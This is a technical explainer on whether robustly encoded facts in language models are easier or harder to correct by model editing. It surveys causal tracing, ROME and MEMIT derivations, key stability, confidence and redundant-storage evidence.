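# Whether robust internal representations of facts ease or impede correcting model errors

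## What it means for a fact to be robustly encoded and for an error to be corrected

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They store information about capitals, birthdays and chemical formulas in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of this information is wrong, and developers would like to correct single errors without retraining the whole model, which is called model editing. Models also encode some facts more robustly than others. It is an open question whether robustness makes errors easier or harder to correct, partly because researchers have meant at least five different things by it.

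Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example (France, capital, Paris), which a tester can check by giving the model the words "The capital of France is" and reading what comes next. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a correction should replace that old answer with the new answer, Canberra, to match the correct triple (Australia, capital, Canberra).

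### How a model recalls a capital

The prompt "The capital of Australia is" enters the model as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one position to another, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from the vector at "Australia". The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and many researchers describe it as a store of keys and values: when the incoming vector matches a key, the layer adds the content that goes with it. Neither part overwrites what was there before. At every position,

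vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + MLP output,

and this running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the faulty model, "Sydney" comes out on top.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how a fact travels along this route. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, and about as many for the larger GPT-J, and stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%.

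Geva and colleagues ran further tests, switching off attention or MLP layers, and arrived at a three-step account. First, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty tokens that best matched this vector came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Second, information about the relation reaches the last position. Third, attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. For example, the vector for "Australia" would carry Sydney, Canberra, kangaroos and much else, and "capital" would select Canberra. The extraction step appeared in about 70% of predictions. The study covered only correct answers, so applying the account to errors is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

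*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) shows that some attention heads respond to the relation and hardly at all to the subject, so they make many answers of the right type more likely, whatever the country. This explains why wrong answers of the right type appear among the model's top candidates. An error can therefore arise in what the model has attached to "Australia" or in how the last position selects from it.

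A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of three models by whether the model consistently gave the correct answer under plain prompts. They then steered the models by pushing their internal vectors in a chosen direction during processing. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors where the model had the knowledge, but less than 8% of those where it didn't. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge came with high certainty. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in one setting and Canberra in another presumably needs a different repair from one that has only ever linked Australia to Sydney.

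### Five senses of "robust"

In the most familiar sense, a fact is robustly encoded when the model is confident, meaning it gives its answer a high probability. A tester can read that probability directly, or estimate it by sampling many times and counting how often the answer appears. If the model answers "Sydney" in all 30 of 30 samples, that is the highest confidence the count can show.

Stability means that the answer stays the same when the prompt changes. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with pairs such as "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on", and measured how often two paraphrases produced the same answer. For BERT-large, an early language model, they did so 61.1% of the time. The measure also applies to errors, because it counts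 agreement whether or not the answer is right. On facts that BERT-large got wrong under every pattern, its answers agreed 48.1% of the time. However, a program that always gave the most common object for each relation would score 100%, so a stable error may be a default guess rather than a stored fact. Stability can also cover changes other than wording, such as a new question format or misleading text in the prompt.

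A fact's frequency is a property of the training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often a fact's subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, a common proxy for how often the text stated the fact. This proxy is less reliable for errors, because every travel article that mentions Australia and Sydney would count as exposure to the false claim that Sydney is the capital.

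A fact is stored redundantly if the model can still recall it when one internal route is disabled. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested for this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* by searching for a second set of layers that is sufficient to produce the answer, and found one for about 80% of facts.

Compact or linear organisation, finally, means that one simple rule recovers the answers for a whole relation. Merullo and colleagues used eight examples per relation to fit a rule consisting of a matrix and an offset, which turn the subject's vector into the vector that yields the object. They scored the rule on faithfulness, which is how often it gives the same answer as the full model, and on causality, which is how often an edit to the subject's vector, calculated from the rule, switches the model to another subject's answer. For example,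 an edit might make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) instead used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the subject's vector and tested on new subjects. These scores describe relations more than single facts, so a model could encode the relation between countries and capitals linearly and still have the wrong capital for Australia.

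### A worked measure of confidence

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025) proposes the Factual Robustness Score, a single number for how firmly a model holds an answer. The score combines entropy and temperature. Entropy, H, measures how widely the model's probability is spread across tokens. On the paper's scale, it is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when ten tokens have equal shares. Temperature, t, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling, by raising each one to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable.

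For each of five models and three question sets, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2 and ran every question ten times at each step. The breaking temperature, T, is the first at which fewer than half of the answers were right. They then computed

f = (1 − H)^d × (T + 1) − H / (T + 1)

score = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

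where d, at least 1, sets how harshly the score treats uncertainty. The second line squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An answer that never broke up to t = 2.0 scored 1.

Suppose the faulty model gives Sydney 60%, Canberra 30% and Melbourne 10%, and each city is one token. Then H is 0.39. Sydney still has just over 50% at t = 1.6 but falls below 50% at t = 1.8, so T is 1.8. With d = 1, f is about 1.57 and the score is about 0.72. If the split were 90%, 8% and 2%, Sydney would still have 69% at t = 2.0, and its score would be 1.

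With d = 1, average robustness scores ranged from 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model to 0.94 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Numerical answers tended to be the most robust and people's names the least. These results don't cover errors, because Fastowski and colleagues scored only correct answers and filtered out the confident mistakes, which a correction most needs to address. As the example shows, the formula would work on the wrong answer, Sydney, as well as on the correct one, Canberra. But it would still measure confidence, because the wording of the question stays fixed and, for a one-token answer, entropy and breaking temperature both follow from the same list of probabilities. The two measures overlap only partly, with a correlation that averaged −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

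### Why the senses come apart

A model can see a fact many times, reproduce it with near-certainty and still fail to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people. The models learned the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each detail. But when each person had only one biography, the models could answer almost no questions about the other half, even after 1,350 exposures per person. Training on five differently worded and reordered biographies per person raised accuracy on those questions from 9.7% to 96.6%. Probes of the models' internal vectors suggested that models trained on single biographies had tied a person's employer to the details that preceded it in the text, while models trained on varied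 biographies could retrieve the employer from the name alone.

A model that consistently answers a question correctly can still get it wrong when the prompt contains misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly in all 30 samples. Its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Answers were more likely to stay correct when the model also did well on neighbouring questions, such as those about the career of the person in the answer. In one such test of the same model, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the answers whose neighbouring questions it handled best and by 28.8% for those whose neighbouring questions it handled worst.

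A model can similarly encode a fact for one question format but not another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts, including capitals, through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. They examined cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format, such as open questions, and could generally handle another, such as multiple choice. In 47.9% of these cases, the model still could not retrieve the fact in the second format, although it should have been able to if both formats drew on a shared store. In other models, they found small sets of components whose removal damaged one fact in one format and barely affected the rest. They warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others unchanged. For example, a developer could correct Australia's capital to Canberra in sentence completion, and the model could still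 answer Sydney in multiple choice.

Frequency and linear organisation are more closely related. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence counts and causality. Among the exceptions, one model named the constellation of a star with 84% accuracy although causality was only 44%, and those pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average. Mehri and Schütze examined what linear organisation adds when frequency is controlled for. They gave each answer in a relation an arbitrary label (Europe becomes "crab"), fine-tuned models on some subjects, and tested whether the models gave the correct labels for the remaining subjects. Across 70 relations, linear readability before fine-tuning correlated with success at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models, and still at 0.70 to 0.82 after controls for recall accuracy, frequency and the size of the relation. So two relations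 that a model recalls equally well may respond differently to new training. They did not test whether the same holds when the training contradicts what the model has already learned.

### What counts as a correction

A correction can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so editing research scores several things separately.

| Measure | Example of a test after the correction | Result wanted |
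|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The exact prompt used for the correction, "The capital of Australia is" | Canberra |
| Generalisation | A rewording, "Australia has its capital in" | Canberra |
| Specificity | "The capital of New Zealand is" and "The Opera House with the white sails is in" | Wellington and Sydney, as before |
| Propagation | "The capital of the country where Uluru stands is" | Canberra |
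| Durability | The original prompt again, after further training or under misleading context | Canberra, with no reversion to Sydney |

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) illustrates generalisation and specificity with an edit to GPT-2 XL that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After a good edit, the model described Curie as a physician across various wordings of the prompt, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. With some editing methods, the model also began to describe Millikan as a biologist or a medical scientist.

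An edit's measured specificity depends heavily on which other facts are tested. CounterFact, a widely used benchmark, tests the same relation for other subjects. After an edit to one person's mother tongue, for example, it checks whether the model still gives Montesquieu's as French. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a modified version that places the edited statement directly before the question about another subject. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) adds a check on other facts about the same subject. After an edit to one fact about Australia, this might test the country's currency or official language.

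There are four main ways to correct a model's error. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on text that contains the new answer. Locate-then-edit methods, of which ROME is the best known, find the weights where a fact seems to be stored and then change them. A developer can also state the fact in the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied what happens when the prompt conflicts with a memorised fact. Its prompts first give London as the capital of Poland and then ask for the capital, so the model can answer with either London or the memorised Warsaw. Unlearning trains a model to lose a fact without replacing it.

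Unlearning experiments therefore test only half of correcting an error. They can show how hard it is to remove the wrong answer, Sydney, but afterwards the model may output Melbourne or nothing useful. The experiments don't teach the model the correct answer, Canberra, so they can't measure how readily it learns that answer.

### Three views

Few authors hold any of the following views in pure form, and each draws on several lines of work.

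One view is that robustness makes errors easier to correct, because when a fact is strongly encoded and well organised, an editor has a definite place to change it, and the change carries over to the many prompts that depend on it.

The opposing view is that robustness makes errors harder to correct. If a model gives a wrong answer confidently, was often trained on it, or stores it redundantly, that answer competes with its replacement, remains in pathways the correction didn't change, and may return later.

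The remaining view is that where and how firmly a model stores a fact matters less for correcting an error than the correction method, the data it uses and the test applied afterward.

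## The case that robust encodings make correction easier

An error should be easier to correct if the model stores it in one place. For example, a model might wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital. If it retrieves that answer from the same internal location however the question is worded, an editor only has to change that location. If it uses a different mechanism for each wording, the editor has to find and change all of them.

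The case draws on research into locate-then-edit methods and on a separate debate about how neural networks organise what they learn. It covers only two senses of robustness, stability across phrasings and compact organisation. It gives no reason to expect that confident or redundantly stored errors are easy to correct.

### Finding the address

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) grew out of causal tracing, a technique that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced. Tracing takes three runs. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle, while the researchers record every internal vector. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which obscures most of the information about the subject. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore the clean vector at one chosen position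 and layer. If restoring that vector alone makes Seattle likely again, recall of the fact passes through it.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. Some facts differed from this pattern, such as one about "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was the first word, "Windows".

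ROME's developers also tried edits at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over best to rewordings around layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing. That match holds on average across facts, but later researchers have questioned whether tracing identifies the right layer to edit for an individual fact.

### Rewriting one entry

The first matrix in an MLP layer, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the incoming vector into a key, k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, v. ROME edits W. Most locate-then-edit methods still do this, using a key from the subject's last token, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

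Put all the keys that the layer already handles side by side in a matrix K, and their values in a matrix V. The derivation assumes that training found the W with the smallest squared error ‖WK − V‖². At that minimum,

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ.

The editor wants a new matrix, Ŵ, that sends the key for Australia, k\*, exactly to a new value, v\*, and disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

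The standard method for a minimum with an exact condition adds one unknown multiplier for each component of v\*. With these multipliers collected in a vector L, the minimum satisfies

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + L k\*ᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from this one, and writing C for K Kᵀ, leaves (Ŵ − W) C = L k\*ᵀ. If C has an inverse, then

Ŵ = W + L (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* now fixes L:

L = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ k\*).

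The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer gives now. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the layer's output for k\* shifts by exactly that gap. A column multiplied by a row makes a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. Nobody can list every key a trained layer handles, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

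ROME computes k\* by placing about 50 short random passages before the subject's name and averaging the keys at the name's last token. It finds v\* by searching for a value that makes the model complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra but barely changes how it continues "Australia is a". The averaging relies on stability, because the mean is a useful address only if the keys are similar.

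### How much of the change a rewording receives

Multiplying Ŵ by any other key k gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Every key therefore receives the same change, multiplied by a fraction that depends on how closely the key matches k\*. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0), the fraction is the first component of k. A rewording with key (0.8, 0.6) receives 0.8 of the change, and one with key (0.3, 0.95) receives 0.3.

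Whether the same edit succeeds depends on how stable the key is. Suppose Sydney's score leads Canberra's by 2 under every wording before the edit, and the full change shifts the scores by 4, putting Canberra ahead by 2. If scores move in proportion to the change, the first rewording gets a shift of 3.2, and the model answers Canberra by a margin of 1.2. The second gets a shift of 1.2, so Sydney still leads by 0.8.

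In a model that processes text from left to right, words after the subject cannot affect the subject's key, so "Australia has its capital in" and "Australia, whose capital is" produce the same key at "Australia". The key can change when other text comes before the subject, or when the question uses another name for it, such as "the Commonwealth of Australia".

The formula also applies to other subjects. If New Zealand's key were (0.8, 0.6), it would receive 0.8 of Australia's correction, so a good key must be distinctive as well as stable. The matrix C helps by discounting directions that many stored keys share. Take k\* = (0.8, 0.6) and a second key (1, 0). If C is the identity, the second key receives 0.8 of the change. If the first direction is common, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, it receives only 0.38. This protects New Zealand if (1, 0) is its key, but weakens the correction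 if (1, 0) belongs to a rewording about Australia. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for editing several facts about one subject without this discount. In a case study of edits to facts about Imo State, Nigeria, the model edited with this method gave the new answer to an instruction-style question where a rival method failed, and an unrelated fact was unchanged.

ROME's results on CounterFact are consistent with the idea that a fact has a location where it can be edited. After editing GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 100% of the exact prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the original answer was more probable in 75.4% of tests, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on neighbours. Capping how far each weight could move during fine-tuning raised the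 neighbour score to 70.3% but lowered the paraphrase score to 48.7%.

A model with an explicit lookup memory provides a more direct test because researchers can observe whether a question reaches the edited entry. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports 2,000 successive edits to such a memory, which the model consults by matching short word sequences. Of 4,000 paraphrases, 98.05% activated an entry for the edited fact, and between 97% and 99% of those produced the new answer. The 1.95% that did not activate such an entry accounted for half of all failures. However, ordinary models have to learn their addresses, whereas this memory's designers built them in.

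The match between question and key also seems to matter in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using text on both sides. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that ROME edits carried over to paraphrases somewhat better when made at later tokens of the subject's name. The paper's explanation is that later tokens take in more of the context, so a slightly wider range of keys triggers the edit.

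### Spreading the change over several layers

When a fact depends on several layers, they can share a correction, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied causal tracing to GPT-J and found that MLP layers 3 to 8 jointly carried recall at the subject's last token. Their method, MEMIT, first finds the vector needed at that token after layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the missing change, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the edit is meant to supply the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit, because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

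MEMIT inserts many facts at once. For a batch with keys K₁ and desired values M₁, the change to a layer's matrix is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁.

C₀ has the same role as C, and its adjustable weight sets how strongly the method protects old associations. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't force any key to reach its new value exactly. For example, if C₀ is the identity matrix and the only key is (1, 0), a layer makes only half of the requested change. Later layers can make up some of the difference because MEMIT remeasures the remaining gap at each layer.

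Meng and colleagues tested 10,000 edits that supplied GPT-J with correct answers to factual questions. MEMIT raised accuracy on these questions from 26.4% to 96.7%, and the edited model also answered 89.7% of paraphrases correctly. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left accuracy at 21.0% on the edited questions and 0.9% on the unrelated ones. An editing method can therefore correct facts that several layers share, provided those layers all read the subject at the same token. MEMIT is less useful for an error that the model also reaches from other tokens or by other routes.

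### One shared copy or many partial ones

The argument from organisation starts with research on networks that generate images. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a network can organise the same knowledge. In a unified factored representation, the network stores each piece of information once, reuses it wherever it applies and keeps independent pieces separate. In a fractured entangled representation, it stores several partial copies of the same piece, and these interfere with pieces that should be independent.

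They give the example of a network with one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. If it learns a better method in calculus, its arithmetic in physics doesn't improve. The same argument applies to facts. Suppose that a model stores Australia's capital separately for sentence completion, multiple choice and travel questions, and that a correction has a 90% chance of fixing each copy, independently of the others. It then fixes all three only 73% of the time. If the three uses shared one copy, the correction would fix them all 90% of the time. Entanglement adds a second problem, because each repair may disturb something else. Elhelo and colleagues found separate encodings for different question formats, which suggests that language models do fracture some facts.

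The picture networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users repeatedly chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from them. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one network draws one image. Kumar and colleagues took a network that had evolved to draw a skull. They trained a second network of the same shape by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, until its skull looked identical. Each internal neuron also gives one number per pixel, so they could display each neuron's output as an image.

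Inside the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer. When the researchers varied single weights in the evolved network, some weights changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, and the rest of the skull stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture without any such order. The wink is the closest parallel to correcting a fact, because it makes a local exception and leaves the shared structure in place.

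These sweeps show how the two networks respond to arbitrary changes, which is weaker evidence than comparing how quickly they learn a particular correction. A skull also has regularities, such as symmetry, that a network can exploit, whereas no rule would let it work out that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer a hypothesis supported by examples of behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, perhaps because its procedures for adding had merged, or because more training examples had hidden the fractures. Kumar and colleagues expect fracturing to be worst on topics with little training data. If they are right, facts that appear often in training should be better organised and, on this argument, easier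 to correct.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tested whether gradient descent can produce tidier networks. They trained a second network, a unified factored organizer, alongside the main one. The organizer squeezes the main network's internal activity into as few as two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The main network then has to reduce

task error + λ × reconstruction error,

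where λ sets the pressure towards regularity. The organizer learns only from the examples it already reconstructs best, so it doesn't simply adapt to irregular activity. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetric neurons, though the quality varied with the random starting weights.

The team also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Such models often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones, and researchers call this late improvement grokking. With weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small, the median model needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best organizer cut this to 8,000 steps. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of the eight runs never reached 99%. Some of the benefit may come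 from compression alone, since an untrained organizer with fixed random weights also made some models learn about three times as fast.

These results link regular organisation to faster learning of a general rule, whereas a correction has to replace one answer the model has already learned. Sheppard and colleagues did not test large language models, and they describe the evidence on them as mixed. Other researchers have found regular internal structures for days of the week and colours, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed without altering its meaning.

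### Can a model's own keys be stable and specific?

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, challenge the assumption that a trained model provides usable addresses at all. They argue that its own keys can't be both stable across contexts and specific to one fact. Their measure of how well a key matches the edit is

β = kᵀC⁻¹k\*,

the same quantity that determined the fraction in the example above. For a correction to work on every wording and spare everything else, they require

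β ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (a‖v\*‖) for every key of the edited fact, and

|β| ≤ ε₃ / (b‖v\*‖) for every unrelated key.

Here ε₁ is the old answer's lead before the edit, ε₂ is the lead the new answer should have afterwards, and ε₃ is the lead of an unrelated fact's own answer over the new answer. a and b measure how strongly a change in the value can shift the final scores, a for the old and new answers and b for the worst case among all words. A larger v\* lowers both limits by the same factor, so an editor who uses a larger v\* to reach distant rewordings puts more unrelated facts at risk.

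Robustness can mean a stable key, which makes the first condition easier to satisfy, or a confident error, which makes it harder by raising ε₁. If Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates, Sydney's logit is higher by about 2.2 when the model gives it 90% probability and by about 4.6 at 99%. For an edit meant to give Canberra 90%, the more confident error raises the required match by about 50%, unless the editor also enlarges v\*.

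Yan and colleagues compared keys in LLaMA-2 to see whether real keys meet these conditions, scoring a perfect match as 1.0. When they renamed the subject, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", or shuffled its tokens, the match generally fell below 0.4. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text left it between 0.2 and 0.9. They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys close to the key of an edited subject. The nearest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe".

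Edit failures followed the same pattern as these shifts. After ROME edits, the model gave the new answer on every original prompt, but on only about 62% of prompts with a renamed subject and 90% of those with long unrelated text. Success fell to about 13% when the subject's tokens were out of order, but this matters less because few users would write a name as "ia Sloven". On ordinary paraphrases, ROME scored 63.8%, far below the 96.4% on GPT-2 XL. Part of that gap comes from stricter scoring, because here the new answer had to be the model's top choice, not just more probable than the old one.

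The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence for collisions. The limit on unrelated keys guarantees safety in the worst case, so a key can exceed it without doing harm if the change pushes the scores in a harmless direction. ROME left 96.1% of the related facts in the test intact. The bounds also assume that the edited layer affects the answer through a single attention step. Renamed subjects still produced the new answer more than half the time despite their poor match, probably because ROME's new values are much larger than the ones they replace.

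As a remedy, Yan and colleagues add a small trained module, the Robust Edit Pathway, which adjusts keys before they reach W. One part moves keys from different names and contexts towards k\*. The other part is a gate that controls whether each token's key is adjusted. The table shows results on CounterFact for names not used to train the module.

| Model and method | New answer with a renamed subject | Other facts left intact |
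|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 62.6% → 75.5% | 96.1% → 94.6% |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT | 73.4% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 90.8% |
| Mistral, ROME | 71.8% → 84.8% | 94.1% → 92.8% |
| Mistral, MEMIT | 82.4% → 89.2% | 89.2% → 85.5% |
| Qwen2, ROME | 62.7% → 75.6% | 95.6% → 91.0% |
| Qwen2, MEMIT | 74.8% → 89.7% | 90.3% → 81.8% |

Yan and colleagues' module makes the keys more stable, and edits then generalise better, which supports the mechanism behind the case for robustness. The result is weaker evidence that robustly encoded errors are easier to correct, because Yan and colleagues report averages over many facts and don't compare facts whose keys were already stable with facts whose keys were not. The module also lets editors add stability that the model lacked, though it reduced performance on other facts by between 0.4 percentage points (for MEMIT on LLaMA-2) and 16.1 (for EMMET, a related method, on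 Qwen2).

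## The case that robust encodings entrench errors

An edit can reach the right place in a model and still fail, because the old answer is too strong there or because the model can produce it by another route. The argument that robustness makes errors harder to correct is therefore based mainly on the model's confidence in the old answer and on redundant storage, but also on how many surrounding facts imply that answer. The evidence comes from separate research on training, damaged networks and unlearning, and little of it involves correcting a real mistake.

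### How far a confident answer has to move

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. Suppose that Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates for Australia's capital. The difference between their logits is the log-odds in favour of the old answer:

g = ln(probability of Sydney / probability of Canberra).

A correction has to bring g down to zero, where the answers are level, and then below it.

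Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the model in the direction that most reduces a loss. Here the loss is −ln(probability of Canberra). If training could adjust the two logits directly, each step would raise Canberra's by ηp and lower Sydney's by ηp, where p is Sydney's current probability and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The log-odds therefore fall by 2ηp per step. Since p = 1/(1 + e^−g), adding up the steps needed to get from g to zero gives

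steps to even odds ≈ (g + 1 − e^−g) / 2η.

The table shows the result for a learning rate of 0.1. Its last column shows what happens if training only pushes Sydney down.

| Sydney's probability | Log-odds | Steps when training towards Canberra | Steps when training away from Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 15 | 51 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 28 | 513 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 40 | about 5,000 |

When a model that answers Sydney is trained towards Canberra, each extra nine in Sydney's initial probability (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) multiplies its odds by about ten but adds only about 12 training steps. Confidence slows the correction only modestly because the gradient on the logits is proportional to Sydney's probability, so it is close to its maximum whenever the model is confidently wrong.

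Training the model away from "Sydney" is a simple form of unlearning called gradient ascent. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested it as one of five unlearning methods. Each step lowers the log-odds by 2η(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 1, so the number of steps becomes (g + e^g − 1) / 2η. A confident error could therefore look deeply entrenched in an unlearning experiment but be corrected quickly by training on the right answer. The contrast is probably smaller in practice, since fine-tuning often uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients.

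Real training changes logits by changing weights, and this can matter more than the model's confidence in an error. Suppose training adjusts only the model's last matrix, which multiplies a final vector h to give the logits. One step then moves the logits by the amount above times ‖h‖², the squared length of h. If ‖h‖² is 4 for an error held at 99% confidence and 1 for an error held at 90%, the first takes only 7 steps to correct and the second takes 15. The model also uses the same weights for other prompts, so a step towards answering "Canberra" may disturb its answer for New Zealand's capital, and training that preserves that answer may undo part of the correction.

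A real model also spreads probability over many candidate answers. If Sydney has 90% and Canberra 0.01%, with other cities sharing the rest, the log-odds between them are 9.1, more than in the 99.9% case above. The distance depends on how unlikely the new answer is as well as how confident the model is in the old one.

*LMEnt* (2025), a set of language models with fully annotated training data, provides some indirect support outside the toy model. A false statement in the prompt changed the model's answer less often when the original fact had been common in training. This can't confirm the step count, because the weights stayed fixed.

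### Backup routes to the same answer

Researchers often test what part of a model does by ablating it, which means replacing its output, for instance with its output on an unrelated prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one layer at a time on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often raised the same answer's logit more than it had before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributed 3 points to an answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.9.

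This self-repair is weaker evidence of duplicate storage than it first appears. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families and found that the amount of repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. They estimated that perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the stream, so normalisation gives the remaining components more influence, which can preserve an answer even if the model has no second copy of the fact.

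Layers also counteract each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite). The later layer also adjusted its reversal to the size of that contribution, so if an edit enlarges one layer's output, the next layer might cancel some of the change. However, Patrawala and colleagues did not test edits. ROME also chooses its new value with the later layers running, so it should already allow for such cancellation on the edited prompt.

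Studies of individual neurons in the MLP layers give more direct evidence of duplicates. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that, for some facts, either of two sets of neurons could support the answer, so the model lost the fact only when both were suppressed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search to larger groups. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups cut the answer's probability by 9% on average, and suppressing all of them cut it by 56%.

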